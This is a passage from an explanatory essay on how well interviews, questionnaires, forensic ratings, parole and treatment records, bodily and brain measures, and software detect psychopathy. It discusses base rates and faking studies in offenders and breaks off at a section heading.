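People who have known someone for longer have seen how that person behaves when kindness is inconvenient. Joshua Miller, Shayne Jones and Donald Lynam (2011) found that 64 community members' scores on three measures of psychopathy agreed strongly with informants' reports about them. Researchers have since compared students' self-ratings with their roommates' ratings of them, in one study using 164 pairs, and found moderate to strong agreement on boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Meanness, which the British students missed on the second day of term, seems to be visible to roommates.

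Self-reports and peer reports agreed less among military recruits and college students. Peers largely agreed with one another about who showed features of personality disorders, but their reports correlated with self-reports at only 0.22 to 0.30.

Even strong agreement between self-reports and friends' reports is weak evidence about how many people conceal their callousness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 are callous. Forty of them admit it on a questionnaire, and their friends know. The other ten deny it, and their friends think they are kind. The two kinds of report then agree perfectly, yet both miss a fifth of the callous people. Finding those ten would take other evidence, such as records of how they handled money or reports from people they no longer needed.

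The choice of informant may make this worse. If participants nominate their own informants, someone who has used and dropped several friends will probably nominate one he still has. Partners and close colleagues see more than most friends do, but they may also have reasons to excuse what they see. Noticing is also not enough. Babiak's high scorers received poor ratings from colleagues, but their companies did not hold this against them when choosing future leaders.

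### Job interviews

An employer trying to notice callousness in a job interview has less to work with than the roommates or the PCL-R raters had. The interviewer has no prison file and usually no training in psychopathy, and the applicant has prepared to make a good impression. The judges in the experiments above weren't hiring anyone, so their accuracy may not carry over exactly to interviews. But the estimated accuracy for one student watching a clip was 0.13 to 0.22, so there is little reason to expect a single interviewer to do well from manner alone.

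Part of the difficulty is that the signs of psychopathy in the Florida clips, such as warm smiles and lively gestures, would also help most job applicants. According to Gillen's team, the students who watched the prisoners associated psychopathy with being likable and attractive. An interviewer rating communication skills would probably give credit for the same behavior that a judge of psychopathy should treat as a warning.

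People with psychopathic traits may also be better than others at impression management. Ten Brinke's team cite experiments in which people posed an emotion that did not match the picture in front of them, such as smiling at a sad scene. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, especially Factor 1 traits, showed less of their real emotion on their faces, possibly because they had less emotion to hide.

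The study of hedge fund managers suggests that an interview still provides some information. But its researchers were looking for psychopathy and could compare many managers, while an interviewer has to decide about one person at a time.

### Ten psychopaths among a thousand people

Suppose a judge meets 1,000 people, ten of whom are psychopathic. This base rate of 1 percent is close to PCL-R estimates for the general population. The judge correctly flags 70 percent of the psychopathic people and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others.

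| | Psychopathic | Not psychopathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 198 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 792 | 795 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 205 people whom the judge flags are psychopathic, or 3.4 percent. The judge is right about most people and catches most of the psychopaths, but ordinary people are so much more common that they make up nearly all of those flagged. The same judge would seem far more perceptive in a prison where 15.7 percent of the men are psychopathic, as in the PCL-R's reference samples, because about 39 percent of those flagged would be psychopathic.

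The 70 percent is generous, since Satchell and Pearson cite a review that puts typical hit rates for personality judgments at 55 to 70 percent, mostly for ordinary traits such as extraversion. If scores and impressions follow bell curves, a judge with an accuracy of 0.13 who flagged the 20 percent of the group who seemed most psychopathic would catch about 3 of the ten highest scorers. A judge who matched the 40 students' combined accuracy on Factor 1 would catch about 5.

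People with stronger psychopathic traits get slightly higher ratings on average, which researchers can establish with enough judges and enough people to judge. But a stranger's suspicion raises the chance that a particular person is psychopathic only from 1 percent to perhaps 3 percent. That is a reason to check references, but a poor reason to reject or accuse anyone.

A second opinion helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. If a second judge with the same hit and false-alarm rates independently assessed the 205 flagged people, that judge would flag about 5 psychopathic and 40 other people, so 11 percent of those flagged twice would be psychopathic. But the judges in the experiments shared many of their mistakes. If the three psychopathic people the first judge missed are the ones best at seeming kind, a second judge would probably miss them too.

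## Studies of faking good on questionnaires, in interviews and in treatment

Psychologists use the term "faking good" for answering a test or interview to look better than one is. A prisoner whose release depends on an assessment has a strong reason to do this, whereas the students in the first-impression experiments had little reason to lie to the psychologists who tested them. Much of the research concerns offenders, whom courts and prisons assess often and with serious consequences.

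### How to fake a questionnaire

Faking a low score on a psychopathy questionnaire takes little skill, because most of the statements are openly about the traits it measures. Anyone can see that agreeing with a statement about enjoying other people's pain will count against them. On the meanness scale of the TriPM, a man whose honest answers would total 40 of the possible 57 points can score 5 by answering as he thinks a kind person would.

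Honest answers can mislead too. In Aftermath's *Ask the Psychopathy Assessment Expert* (2021), the psychologist Martin Sellbom says that people with psychopathic traits often lack insight into them, and that it is hard to assess the absence of a feeling, such as guilt, in people who rarely feel it. He thinks carefully worded statements can overcome both problems.

To detect faking, psychologists use validity scales, sets of questions designed to show how a person is approaching the test. The Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale has 33 true-or-false statements. Eighteen describe behavior that people approve of but seldom manage, and 15 describe behavior that they disapprove of but often engage in. Someone who claims never to have disliked anyone and never to gossip is probably not being entirely truthful. The PPI-R includes 13 items of this kind. It also has ten bizarre statements that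 even mentally ill people rarely endorse, which help to identify careless answers and "faking bad", or pretending to be disturbed.

Scales that check for faking good pick up exaggerated virtue, but a callous person doesn't have to exaggerate. He can admit that he gossips and loses his temper while denying that he lacks remorse. An unusually conscientious person, however, may truthfully give answers that look fake. In 2015, the PPI-R was the only psychopathy questionnaire with a built-in check for faking good.

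### Detainees who try to look good

Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015), in *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, asked jail detainees with moderate and high levels of psychopathy to make a good impression on three questionnaires, the SRP-4, the LSRP and the PPI-R. Their average scores fell below those of college students and members of the public. The researchers tried to identify the fakers using the PPI-R's virtue items and an index built from the SRP-4. They concluded that the questionnaires were highly susceptible to faking and agreed only modestly with the PCL-R.

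Detainees with more psychopathic traits generally lowered their scores further, but they also started with higher scores, so the larger drop does not by itself show that they were better at deceit. If one man goes from 80 to 50 and another from 65 to 50, the first has dropped twice as far, but both have made the same impression. To show that the first man was the better faker, the researchers would need to find that he ended up with a lower score than the second or that the validity scales were less likely to identify him.

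An experiment in a county jail in the Dallas-Fort Worth area shows more clearly how much people can change their answers. Researchers gave 86 men questionnaires about empathy, promised that no correctional officer would see the answers, and then scored the men on the PCL-R. After a break of about ten minutes, they asked the men to imagine that they were guilty of aggravated assault and that a psychologist's report would decide their sentence. If it described them as dangerous, they would get five to ten years, but if it described them as caring and remorseful, they might get probation. The researchers warned them not to seem too good to be true.

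The analysis covered 81 men, after the researchers excluded three who seemed to be faking in the honest round and two who failed a check on the instructions. Scores rose by 0.81 standard deviations for cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and by 0.72 for affective empathy (sharing those feelings). If scores follow a bell curve, the average faked score was higher than about 79 percent of the honest scores for cognitive empathy and 76 percent for affective empathy.

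When faking good, men with PCL-R scores above 24 raised their scores on three of the five affective scales more than men below 17 did. In the honest round, they had reported only slightly less affective empathy than the others, a difference that wasn't significant. The questionnaires therefore separated the groups poorly even before anyone faked, although a larger sample might have shown a clearer difference.

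The men changed their answers least on a scale about reactions to other people's moods in detached settings, such as watching a film. The researchers thought this was because the men did not see the scale as relevant to seeming sorry for a victim. This suggests that questions with a less obvious purpose are harder to fake. But the scale correlated at only 0.37 with the men's honest answers about responding to the feelings of people close to them, so it cannot replace the questions that are easy to fake.

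The researchers also looked for scores that were too high to believe. On one affective scale, a cutoff above 40 points identified 56 percent of the faked questionnaires and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the honest ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people, assuming a quarter of them are faking.

| | Faking | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 68 | 208 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 682 | 792 |
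| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the flagged people are faking, but 110 fakers pass. The cutoff would probably do worse with other people, because the researchers chose it using the same men they tested it on.

### Volunteers with nothing to gain

Ray, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether people with psychopathic traits usually fake good on questionnaires. In *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*, they combined 45 studies that used a validity scale together with the LSRP or a version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Only three of 82 suitable articles reported the correlations they needed, so the team asked the other researchers for the figures.

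Total psychopathy scores correlated −0.11 with faking good, so about 46 or 47 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy scores would be above average on faking good. The correlation was −0.16 for impulsive and antisocial traits and zero for charming, callous and fearless traits. People with high psychopathy scores were more likely to give answers typical of faking bad, with a correlation of 0.27.

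Ray and colleagues conclude that these results reduce the concern about faking and support the use of self-report scales. But high scorers may not be especially frank, because scales for faking good partly measure real personality traits. An anxious, disorganized person who answers truthfully will score low on them.

A callous man who fakes successfully gets a low psychopathy score and perhaps a high score for faking good, which adds to the negative correlation between the two. The analysis could therefore show that people with high *reported* psychopathy fake less, even if the most callous people faked the most.

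Checking whether people fake good on a questionnaire requires other evidence, such as informant reports, which have often agreed with self-reports. Watts (2015) found that distorted answering did not markedly weaken the validity of self-report psychopathy scales. According to Sellbom, the few studies that directly compared questionnaires with clinicians' ratings found no clear difference in how well they predicted meaningful outcomes.

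Persson and Lilienfeld's caveat, that high scorers are candid only when they have no reason to lie, would reconcile these findings with the jail experiments. Ray and colleagues did not compare confidential tests with tests that had consequences, so their data don't establish this explanation. The Texas experiment is better evidence, because the same men answered the same questions minutes apart and changed their answers when the researchers described a reason to lie. But the researchers also told the men exactly what impression to make. A real defendant has to work that out himself, though he has more at stake and perhaps a lawyer to advise him.

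### Interviews, files and the people who score them

Defendants and prisoners have good reasons to mislead someone scoring them on the PCL-R. Hare and Neumann (2009) explain that the scale measures a clinical condition, but that evaluators routinely use it in legal cases because it predicts new crimes, violence and response to treatment. Clinicians have relied on it when advising courts on sentences, indefinite detention and whether to try a juvenile as an adult.

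The main safeguard against faking is collateral information. If a prisoner tearfully tells the interviewer that he lives for his daughter, but his file shows that he has not answered her letters in six years, the rater can count the tears as evidence of charm or lying. Hare instructs raters not to score the checklist from an interview alone.

Checking a person's file works less well for people who have been successful. A file contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down, and Martin, the 45-year-old sales director, has a personnel file full of praise. Some reports also repeat what the person told an earlier interviewer, so three documents may agree because they all repeat the same lie.

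Raters can also be biased. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving experts about who had hired them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in return for agreeing to do paid work for a state agency. Weeks later, the experts met an attorney and scored offenders from case files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense, but all 108 who did the scoring received the same four files.

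The experts used the PCL-R and the Static-99R, a tool for predicting whether sexual offenders will reoffend. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. With a difference that large, about 80 percent of the experts on the prosecution's side would score a man above the defense side's average. If experts' PCL-R scores for the same man had a standard deviation of 4 points, the gap would be 3.4 points, enough to move him from 28 to above the usual cutoff of 30.

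The bias was much larger on the PCL-R, the more subjective of the two tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. One would expect this, because the Static-99R mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions, while a PCL-R rater has to judge things like remorse. Not every expert was biased, but Big Think points out that the experts spent only about 15 minutes with the attorney, and in real cases they may work with one for much longer.

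The experts in this experiment never met the offenders, so the offenders could not have charmed them. The bias arose when the experts interpreted the files, which are supposed to protect PCL-R scores from the effects of charm. A defendant may still get a lower score from a rater hired by his own side, even if he cannot fool that rater.

### Conditional release

Researchers can use parole decisions to study whether prisoners win release by making a good impression. In *Crime profiles and conditional release performance of psychopathic and non-psychopathic sexual offenders* (2009), Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson examined the files of 310 men who had served time in Canadian federal prisons for sexual or other offences. The psychopathic men were about two and a half times as likely as the others to have obtained conditional release, although they had longer criminal records.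 They also did worse after release.

Porter and his colleagues suspected that the psychopathic men had used their skill at acting to persuade parole boards. This is plausible, but the files do not show why the men were released. In Canada, conditional release includes both parole, for which a prisoner must persuade a board, and statutory release, which the law gives most prisoners after two-thirds of their sentence. Men with many sentences also have more chances to be released. In a stronger test, outsiders who did not know the men's PCL-R scores would rate how convincing their remorse seemed in recordings of parole hearings, and researchers would then check whether these ratings accounted for the extra releases.

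Parole boards sometimes count a high PCL-R score against a prisoner, so the traits it measures could help him at one hearing and hurt him at another.

### Good behavior in treatment

Prison treatment programs reward good conduct, and staff often treat it as a sign that a man has changed. Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree tested this in *Psychopathy, Treatment Behavior, and Sex Offender Recidivism* (1999), using 224 sexual offenders treated in a Canadian prison. They rated each man's behavior in treatment, including his conduct in group sessions and the quality of his homework, then grouped the men by that rating and by whether they scored above or below about 15 on the PCL-R.

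Over an average of less than three years after release, the men who had both higher PCL-R scores and better behavior in treatment were almost three times as likely as the other men to commit a new offense and about five times as likely to commit a serious one, meaning a violent or sexual crime. Many readers took this to mean that psychopathic men had learned to please their therapists. But the "high" group included men with scores as low as 15, half the usual cutoff, and most of the group were not psychopaths by the ordinary definition.

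In *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), Barbaree followed the same men for about five years, using more complete crime records. Higher PCL-R scores still predicted new offenses, but good behavior in treatment no longer made a difference, alone or in combination with psychopathy.

Serious offenses are uncommon over a short period, so a few missing records can greatly change such a result. In an invented example, 10 of 56 men in the high-scoring, well-behaved group and 6 of the other 168 have committed a serious offense, so the first group's rate is five times as high. If better records turned up five more offenders among the 168, it would be less than three times as high.

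The longer follow-up therefore removed the evidence that psychopathic men who behave well in treatment are especially dangerous. But men who participated well were no less likely to reoffend than men who participated badly, so staff could not have used a man's conduct in the program to tell whether his disposition had changed.

### The Oak Ridge program

The best-known claim that treatment makes psychopaths worse comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. From the 1960s it ran a therapeutic community where patients spent most of their time in intensive groups and largely ran one another's treatment. Patients could not simply refuse to take part. Some received LSD and other drugs, and staff shut small groups of naked men in a windowless room for days. In 2020 an Ontario court held the province and two of the psychiatrists liable for harm to former patients.

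*An evaluation of a maximum security therapeutic community for psychopaths and other mentally disordered offenders* (1992), by Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier, compared men who had spent at least two years in the program with similar offenders who hadn't. The researchers scored the PCL-R from files and used a cutoff of 25. The table shows how many men committed a violent offense over an average of about ten years.

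| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 77% | 55% |
| Not psychopathic | 22% | 39% |

The researchers suggested that the program had taught all the patients to recognize feelings, talk about them and behave with more social skill. They thought the non-psychopathic men used these abilities to get along with people, while the psychopathic men used them to exploit people.

They offered this as speculation and could not test it, because nobody had measured the men's social skills before and after treatment. Violent assault also doesn't usually require skill at discussing emotions. The detainees in Texas sounded more caring after a ten-minute break, so a man doesn't need two years of therapy to learn which answers are expected. The drugs, the coercion or the company of other violent men could have made the Oak Ridge patients worse without teaching them anything about empathy.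 Since nobody assigned the men to treatment at random, the treated psychopaths may also have been more dangerous to begin with.

The Oak Ridge findings also include more direct evidence that the staff misjudged patients. Psychopathic patients misbehaved more than others during the program but were just as likely to get positions of trust and early recommendations for release. As in Babiak's companies, the people in charge had evidence of bad conduct and did not act on it.

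*Does treatment really make psychopaths worse?* (2004), a review of 24 studies by Karen D'Silva, Conor Duggan and Lucy McCarthy, found too few with a suitable design to show that it does. In 2002, Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Edward Mulvey had found some evidence that treatment helps, among patients who had recently left psychiatric hospitals. Patients with psychopathic traits who attended at least seven treatment sessions in ten weeks were about a third as likely to be violent in the following ten weeks as similar patients who attended fewer. The reason may be that more stable patients kept more appointments. But the researchers counted violence using official records and interviews with people who knew the patients, as well as the patients' own accounts, so a patient could not have produced this result just by impressing a therapist.

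## Laboratory measures of bodily and brain responses

The interviews, questionnaires and files in the studies of faking all depend on what somebody said or wrote down. People can describe remorse without feeling it, but they cannot easily control how much their palms sweat. Psychologists have therefore measured whether people with psychopathic traits react less than others to threatening or upsetting things. A muted reaction would be valuable evidence about someone like the surgeon, because nobody can tell from her conduct how much she cares. But it would help only if callous people with good records also have muted reactions and cannot produce normal ones at will.

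### Startle, sweat and pupils

People blink at a sudden loud noise, and researchers measure the strength of the blink with electrodes over the muscle below the eye. Most people blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant, such as a picture of an attack. Psychologists call this increase startle potentiation and treat it as a sign of fear. In 1993 Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang measured it in 54 imprisoned sexual offenders. Men with low psychopathy scores blinked harder during unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, while psychopathic men showed the opposite pattern.

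The effect also appears outside prison, though less consistently. Gao and Raine (2010), in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths*, review a study of 353 male twins from the community, in which men high in fearless dominance had weaker startle potentiation and sweated less at unpleasant pictures. In another study, of 99 men and women, highly psychopathic men lacked the usual increase in startle, but highly psychopathic women showed it. Among the psychopathic participants, only those low in anxiety or the wish to avoid harm lacked it.

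Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the hand can detect arousal that observers can't see. *Born this way?*, a review of the causes of psychopathy, describes a meta-analysis of 95 studies by the psychologist Michael Lorber. In the analysis, psychopathic people had lower skin conductance at rest and during tasks, and it rose less in response to events. Heart rate had no clear link with psychopathy.

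Some individual studies find no link between psychopathic traits and bodily arousal. In *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression*, Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance, heart rate and two other signs of arousal in 112 young men with multiple problems while they watched emotional material. None of the measures was related to psychopathic traits. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about nine times in ten, so any correlation in this group was probably weaker than that.

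Pupils widen when people are aroused. *As Far as the Eye Can See*, the pupil study mentioned earlier, measured the pupils of 102 adults from the community as they heard sounds and saw pictures and faces. Their pupils widened more for unpleasant material, but by about the same amount whether or not they scored high on psychopathic traits.

None of these responses measures concern for other people. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, a 2025 study of children, notes that skin conductance reflects general arousal and that startle is a more specific sign of fear. It also notes that weak startle potentiation occurs in community members high in boldness, as well as in offenders high in the emotional and interpersonal features of psychopathy. A bold paramedic who cares deeply about her patients could therefore have the same weak response as a callous man, and an anxious callous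 man could have a normal one.

### Psychopathic people without a conviction

Much of this research began with prisoners, which is a problem for studying callous people who stay out of prison. In 1978 the psychologist Cathy Widom tried to find some by advertising in Boston newspapers for "charming, aggressive, carefree people". Of the 28 men she studied, 64 percent had been arrested as adults but only 18 percent had a conviction. She suggested that the more successful psychopaths would often be arrested but seldom convicted, and would lack the muted bodily responses common among psychopathic prisoners.

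Ishikawa, Raine and colleagues (2001) tested her idea in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*. They recruited volunteers through temporary employment agencies, where they expected psychopathic people to be relatively common, scored them on the PCL-R and checked official criminal records. Sixteen of the psychopathic volunteers had at least one conviction and 13 had none. Twenty-six volunteers without psychopathy served as controls. The title describes both psychopathic groups as criminal, so "successful" meant only that no court had convicted them.

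The volunteers then did a social stress task. *Psychophysiological responses to psychological stress exposure and neural correlates in adults* describes the task as Raine's group used it in a related study, in which participants had two minutes to prepare a speech about their worst faults and two minutes to give it.

Convicted psychopathic people's heart rates rose less than the controls' did. Ishikawa and her colleagues describe the unconvicted psychopathic group's response as stronger than either other group's, although Gao and Raine, in a later summary, claim only that it was stronger than the convicted group's. The unconvicted group also did better than both other groups on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning and must work out the new one. Intelligence doesn't explain this, since neither psychopathic group differed from the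 controls in IQ. The unconvicted group had also experienced more parental absence as children, which seems unlikely to be a protective factor.

With only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, the averages must differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Differences that reach significance in such small studies usually turn out smaller when someone repeats the study. But if the direction of the difference is right, a test developed on convicted men may not work as well on psychopaths who have avoided conviction.

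Suppose the convicted group's heart-rate response averages 0.8 standard deviations below the controls' and the unconvicted group's averages 0.8 above. An assessor flags anyone whose response would fall in the lowest fifth of the controls. If responses in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, the assessor will flag about 48% of the convicted group, 5% of the unconvicted group and 20% of the controls.

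| Group | Share flagged as psychopathic |
|---|---|
| Convicted psychopathic people | 48% |
| Controls | 20% |
| Unconvicted psychopathic people | 5% |

The assessor would find the test useful in prison. Outside prison, unconvicted psychopathic people would be only a quarter as likely as ordinary people to be flagged. Reversing the cutoff to flag strong responses would not help, because the assessor would then mostly flag nervous people.

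Other measures also differed between convicted and unconvicted psychopathic people among volunteers from employment agencies. Raine's group found a smaller amygdala, a brain structure important in fear and other emotions, in convicted psychopathic people but not in unconvicted ones. Gao and Raine recorded the P300, an electrical brain response to a rare sound among common ones. It was weaker than normal in 22 convicted psychopathic people but not in 23 unconvicted ones.

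Iria and Barbosa did find one deficit in both groups. Their 22 criminal and 16 non-criminal psychopathic participants were about equally bad at recognizing fear in faces, and worse at it than people without psychopathy. Gao and Raine think shared emotional deficits like this may explain why both groups are psychopathic, while alertness to danger and good mental control help some psychopathic people avoid getting caught.

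A serious alternative to that theory is that convictions, prison and drug use themselves change how people respond. A man who has been questioned about his faults by police and in court may find a two-minute speech about them less stressful than a man who has not. Iria and Barbosa did not control for drug use or time in prison. Testing people before any of them had been convicted, then following them, would help to separate the two explanations.

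Temporary workers without a conviction also differ greatly from the surgeon. The group most like her in Gao and Raine's review is eight medical students whom Patricia Sutker and Albert Allain labeled "adaptive sociopaths" in 1983. They were more impulsive than eight similar students but scored no lower on empathy. Sutker and Allain thought the students' wish for a respectable profession restrained them. However, Sutker and Allain had chosen them with a clinical questionnaire that is poor at detecting callousness, and seven of the eight admitted they had been arrested.

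### Instructions to empathize

In most of these experiments, people only look or listen. A weak response could mean that a person cannot respond more strongly or does not try to. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by scanning 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control participants with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood flow to estimate brain activity.

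The participants watched films of one hand touching another, sometimes stroking it and sometimes hitting it. At first they just watched. The researchers then told them to "feel with the receiving or the approaching hand" and had them watch again, according to Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too*. The researchers also stroked and hit the participants' own hands in the scanner to identify the brain regions involved in feeling the touch directly.

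When the psychopathic men just watched, those regions were less active than in the controls. When the researchers asked them to try to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller. The University of Groningen (2013) concluded that people with psychopathy seem able to empathize but do so less automatically. It suggested that this combination could let them be ruthless when they hurt someone and sly when they seduce someone. It also said nobody yet knew whether they could switch empathy on and off by themselves. Descriptions of the experiment as the discovery of an "empathy switch" can easily omit this caution.

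*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this reading of the data somewhat speculative because it depends entirely on brain activity. The regions involved in feeling a blow may become active when a person concentrates on another person's hand, whether or not he cares that it hurts. The pattern is also not unique to psychopathy. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains can respond fairly normally to others' experiences when researchers ask for it and less so when they don't. An assessor who treated a weak spontaneous response as a sign of callousness might therefore wrongly judge autistic people to be callous, though many of them care a great deal about others.

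### Trying to feel more

Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, asked people to increase their own emotions instead of sharing someone else's. The 67 participants were on probation or parole around Albuquerque, New Mexico, and 15 had scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. In the scanner they saw 54 unpleasant pictures, including snakes, burn victims and people crying, and 18 neutral ones. Before each picture, a word cued them to watch naturally or to increase or decrease whatever they felt. Shane and Groat gave no advice on how to change the feeling. Participants then rated its strength from 1 to 4.

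When they simply watched, the 15 high scorers responded less than the others in several regions involved in emotion. When the high scorers tried to feel more, the researchers found no region where this group responded less than the others, and its response was about as strong as the other groups' had been during ordinary watching. The high scorers' ratings of their feelings did not differ significantly from the others' in any condition.

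More brain activity might only reflect the effort of following an instruction. To check, Shane and Groat compared trying to feel more with trying to feel less, since both take effort. Regions such as the left insula, which helps to represent bodily feelings, were more active when people tried to feel more. This makes effort a less likely explanation, but the participants were bad at feeling less, which weakens the comparison. Fifteen people are also too few to establish that high scorers respond normally when they try. The PCL-R scores came from interviews without files, which Hare advises against.

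In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners, 37 of them with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, pictures of everyday accidents such as a finger caught in a door. They told the men to imagine the accidents happening to themselves in some blocks of pictures and to someone else in others. The psychopathic men's brains responded typically when they imagined their own pain but atypically when they imagined another person's. Men with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, and the psychopathic men with the highest Factor 1 scores had stronger responses in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

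The ventral striatum responds to many things that catch a person's interest, so researchers cannot conclude from its activity alone that these men enjoyed the thought of other people's pain.

The conflict with Meffert's results may come from the instructions. A man told to imagine an accident happening to someone else can simply picture the scene, while a man told to "feel with" someone has to produce a feeling. Decety's pictures also lasted 1.4 seconds, which left little time to produce a response deliberately. If this explanation is right, psychopathic people can respond to others' pain when told to feel it, but thinking about another person's situation is not enough. A direct test would give the same men both instructions with the same pictures.

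### Seeing what another person sees

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested whether people notice what someone else can see, a simpler ability than empathy. They scored 106 men in a high-security prison on the PCL-R and gave them a computer task. Each picture showed a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. The figure could see either all the dots or only those in front of it. The men had to confirm how many dots they saw or how many the figure saw.

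A participant sees a picture of a figure and two dots, one of them behind the figure, and has to say how many dots he can see himself. The figure's view is irrelevant to the answer, but most people respond more slowly than when they and the figure can see the same dots. Psychologists call this delay altercentric interference, and one explanation is that people register another person's view without meaning to. Egocentric interference is the opposite delay, in which a participant's own view slows his answer about what the figure can see.

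Men with higher PCL-R scores had less altercentric interference, meaning the figure's view distracted them less. They were as distracted by their own view as the other men were by theirs. They could still report the figure's view when the task required it, which helps explain why psychopathic people often do well on tests of understanding other minds. According to *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, the researchers suggested that this pattern lets psychopathic people avoid thinking about how their actions affect others but still take another person's perspective when it serves a goal.

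Researchers mainly dispute what the delay measures. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* cites an experiment in which an arrow or a two-colored block in place of the figure also slowed people down, though less than a figure did. Part of the delay may come from how a pointing object directs attention. If so, the psychopathic men may have been better at ignoring distractions, which fits an older theory that psychopathy involves an unusually narrow focus of attention. Noticing how many dots someone faces is also very different from caring whether that person is in pain.

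### What the experiments imply about the mask

The instruction experiments challenge Cleckley's account of the mask, a fluent surface with no feeling behind it, more than they challenge the other two accounts. If psychopathic people respond normally to others' pain when they try, color blindness is the wrong comparison, because a color-blind person cannot see red by trying.

Cleckley could reply that the scanner detects attention to pain and not its emotional meaning, and Decety's results would partly support him. The high scorers' emotion ratings in Albuquerque are weak evidence against him, because a man who has learned what to say about emotions can also learn which ratings to give.

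A man who hides his indifference to other people has to work out what they see and feel. Drayton's men could do this when asked, but they did it less automatically, which would make it harder to hide indifference all day. Such a man might hide it well in a sales meeting but let it show with a waiter.

The trait view fits the experiments most easily. On this view, a psychopathic person has roughly the usual abilities but pays little attention to other people's feelings unless he has a reason to. The experiments don't establish this, because a person can respond to someone's pain without wanting to relieve it, and nobody tested whether men who had just empathized when told to would give up anything to help the person in the film.

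These results also weaken the idea that bodily and brain responses are hard to control, since Shane and Groat's participants increased theirs without training. A callous applicant who suspected the purpose of a brain scan could give himself the same instruction, to think hard about the people in the pictures, without knowing anything about the insula.

### Inconsistent brain-imaging results

*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 functional MRI studies that together reported 460 locations where brain activity was associated with psychopathy. During tasks, psychopathic people had more activity in the amygdala and nearby regions, although popular accounts often say their amygdala is underactive. They also had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that are usually active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander,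 and less in part of the dorsal anterior cingulate, which is involved in pain and in noticing mistakes.

Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, also found differences in the amygdala and several frontal regions, as well as in the midbrain and part of the parietal lobe. They called their findings preliminary. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* links the core features of psychopathy to abnormalities in the brain's emotional systems and in a fiber bundle connecting the frontal and temporal lobes, but calls for more research on women and people outside institutions.

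Results in women can differ. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* reports that, contrary to the researchers' prediction, women with higher PCL-R scores did not have weaker amygdala and cingulate responses when they saw people harm one another. However, their amygdala activity was less closely coordinated with activity in other brain regions.

Researchers can agree that psychopathic brains differ on average but disagree about where and in which direction. Studies use different tasks, and a meta-analysis of reported locations leaves out the many regions where a study found nothing. Reviewers may make this worse by citing too few null findings. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared studies of brain structure in people scored on the PCL-R with later reviews of those studies. Null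 findings made up a significantly smaller share of the results cited in the reviews than of those reported in the original studies.

For example, ten research teams might each measure 20 brain regions and each find a difference in one region by chance. A reviewer who lists only the differences will describe ten abnormalities in psychopathic brains and leave out the 190 comparisons that found none. These ten chance findings will seem to show a widespread disorder.

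Jalava and colleagues' result concerns brain structure, so it doesn't show that the meta-analyses of brain activity are wrong. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim that a particular brain region distinguishes psychopaths from other people, especially in court, where a brain image can seem more objective than the evidence behind it.

### Software that measures voices and movements

Software can also measure behavior that people rarely monitor in themselves. In *Acoustic Distinctions in the Speech of Male Psychopaths*, Louth, Williamson and colleagues analyzed the speech of ten psychopathic and ten other offenders. They expected the psychopathic men to vary their loudness less when the subject was emotional. The psychopathic men spoke more quietly overall and gave emotional words no more emphasis than neutral ones.

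Aparna Gullapalli, Kent Kiehl and colleagues (2021) used software to track the heads of 507 imprisoned men in videotaped interviews. Men with higher PCL-R scores kept their heads still for longer. The sample was far larger than most in this field, but the link was with the antisocial side of psychopathy, which is the least pronounced side in successful psychopaths.

A program of this kind learns from examples that are already labeled. If the labels are PCL-R scores from prison interviews, it learns to predict the score a trained rater would give a convicted man. Whether it would recognize a callous surgeon is unknown, and nobody could train it to do so without a group of surgeons known to be callous. Ishikawa's results suggest that the signs might even be reversed in successful psychopaths. Software adds consistency and speed, and it can detect a half-second difference in how long someone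 keeps still, but this doesn't help if it is measuring the wrong sign.

### From a group difference to one person

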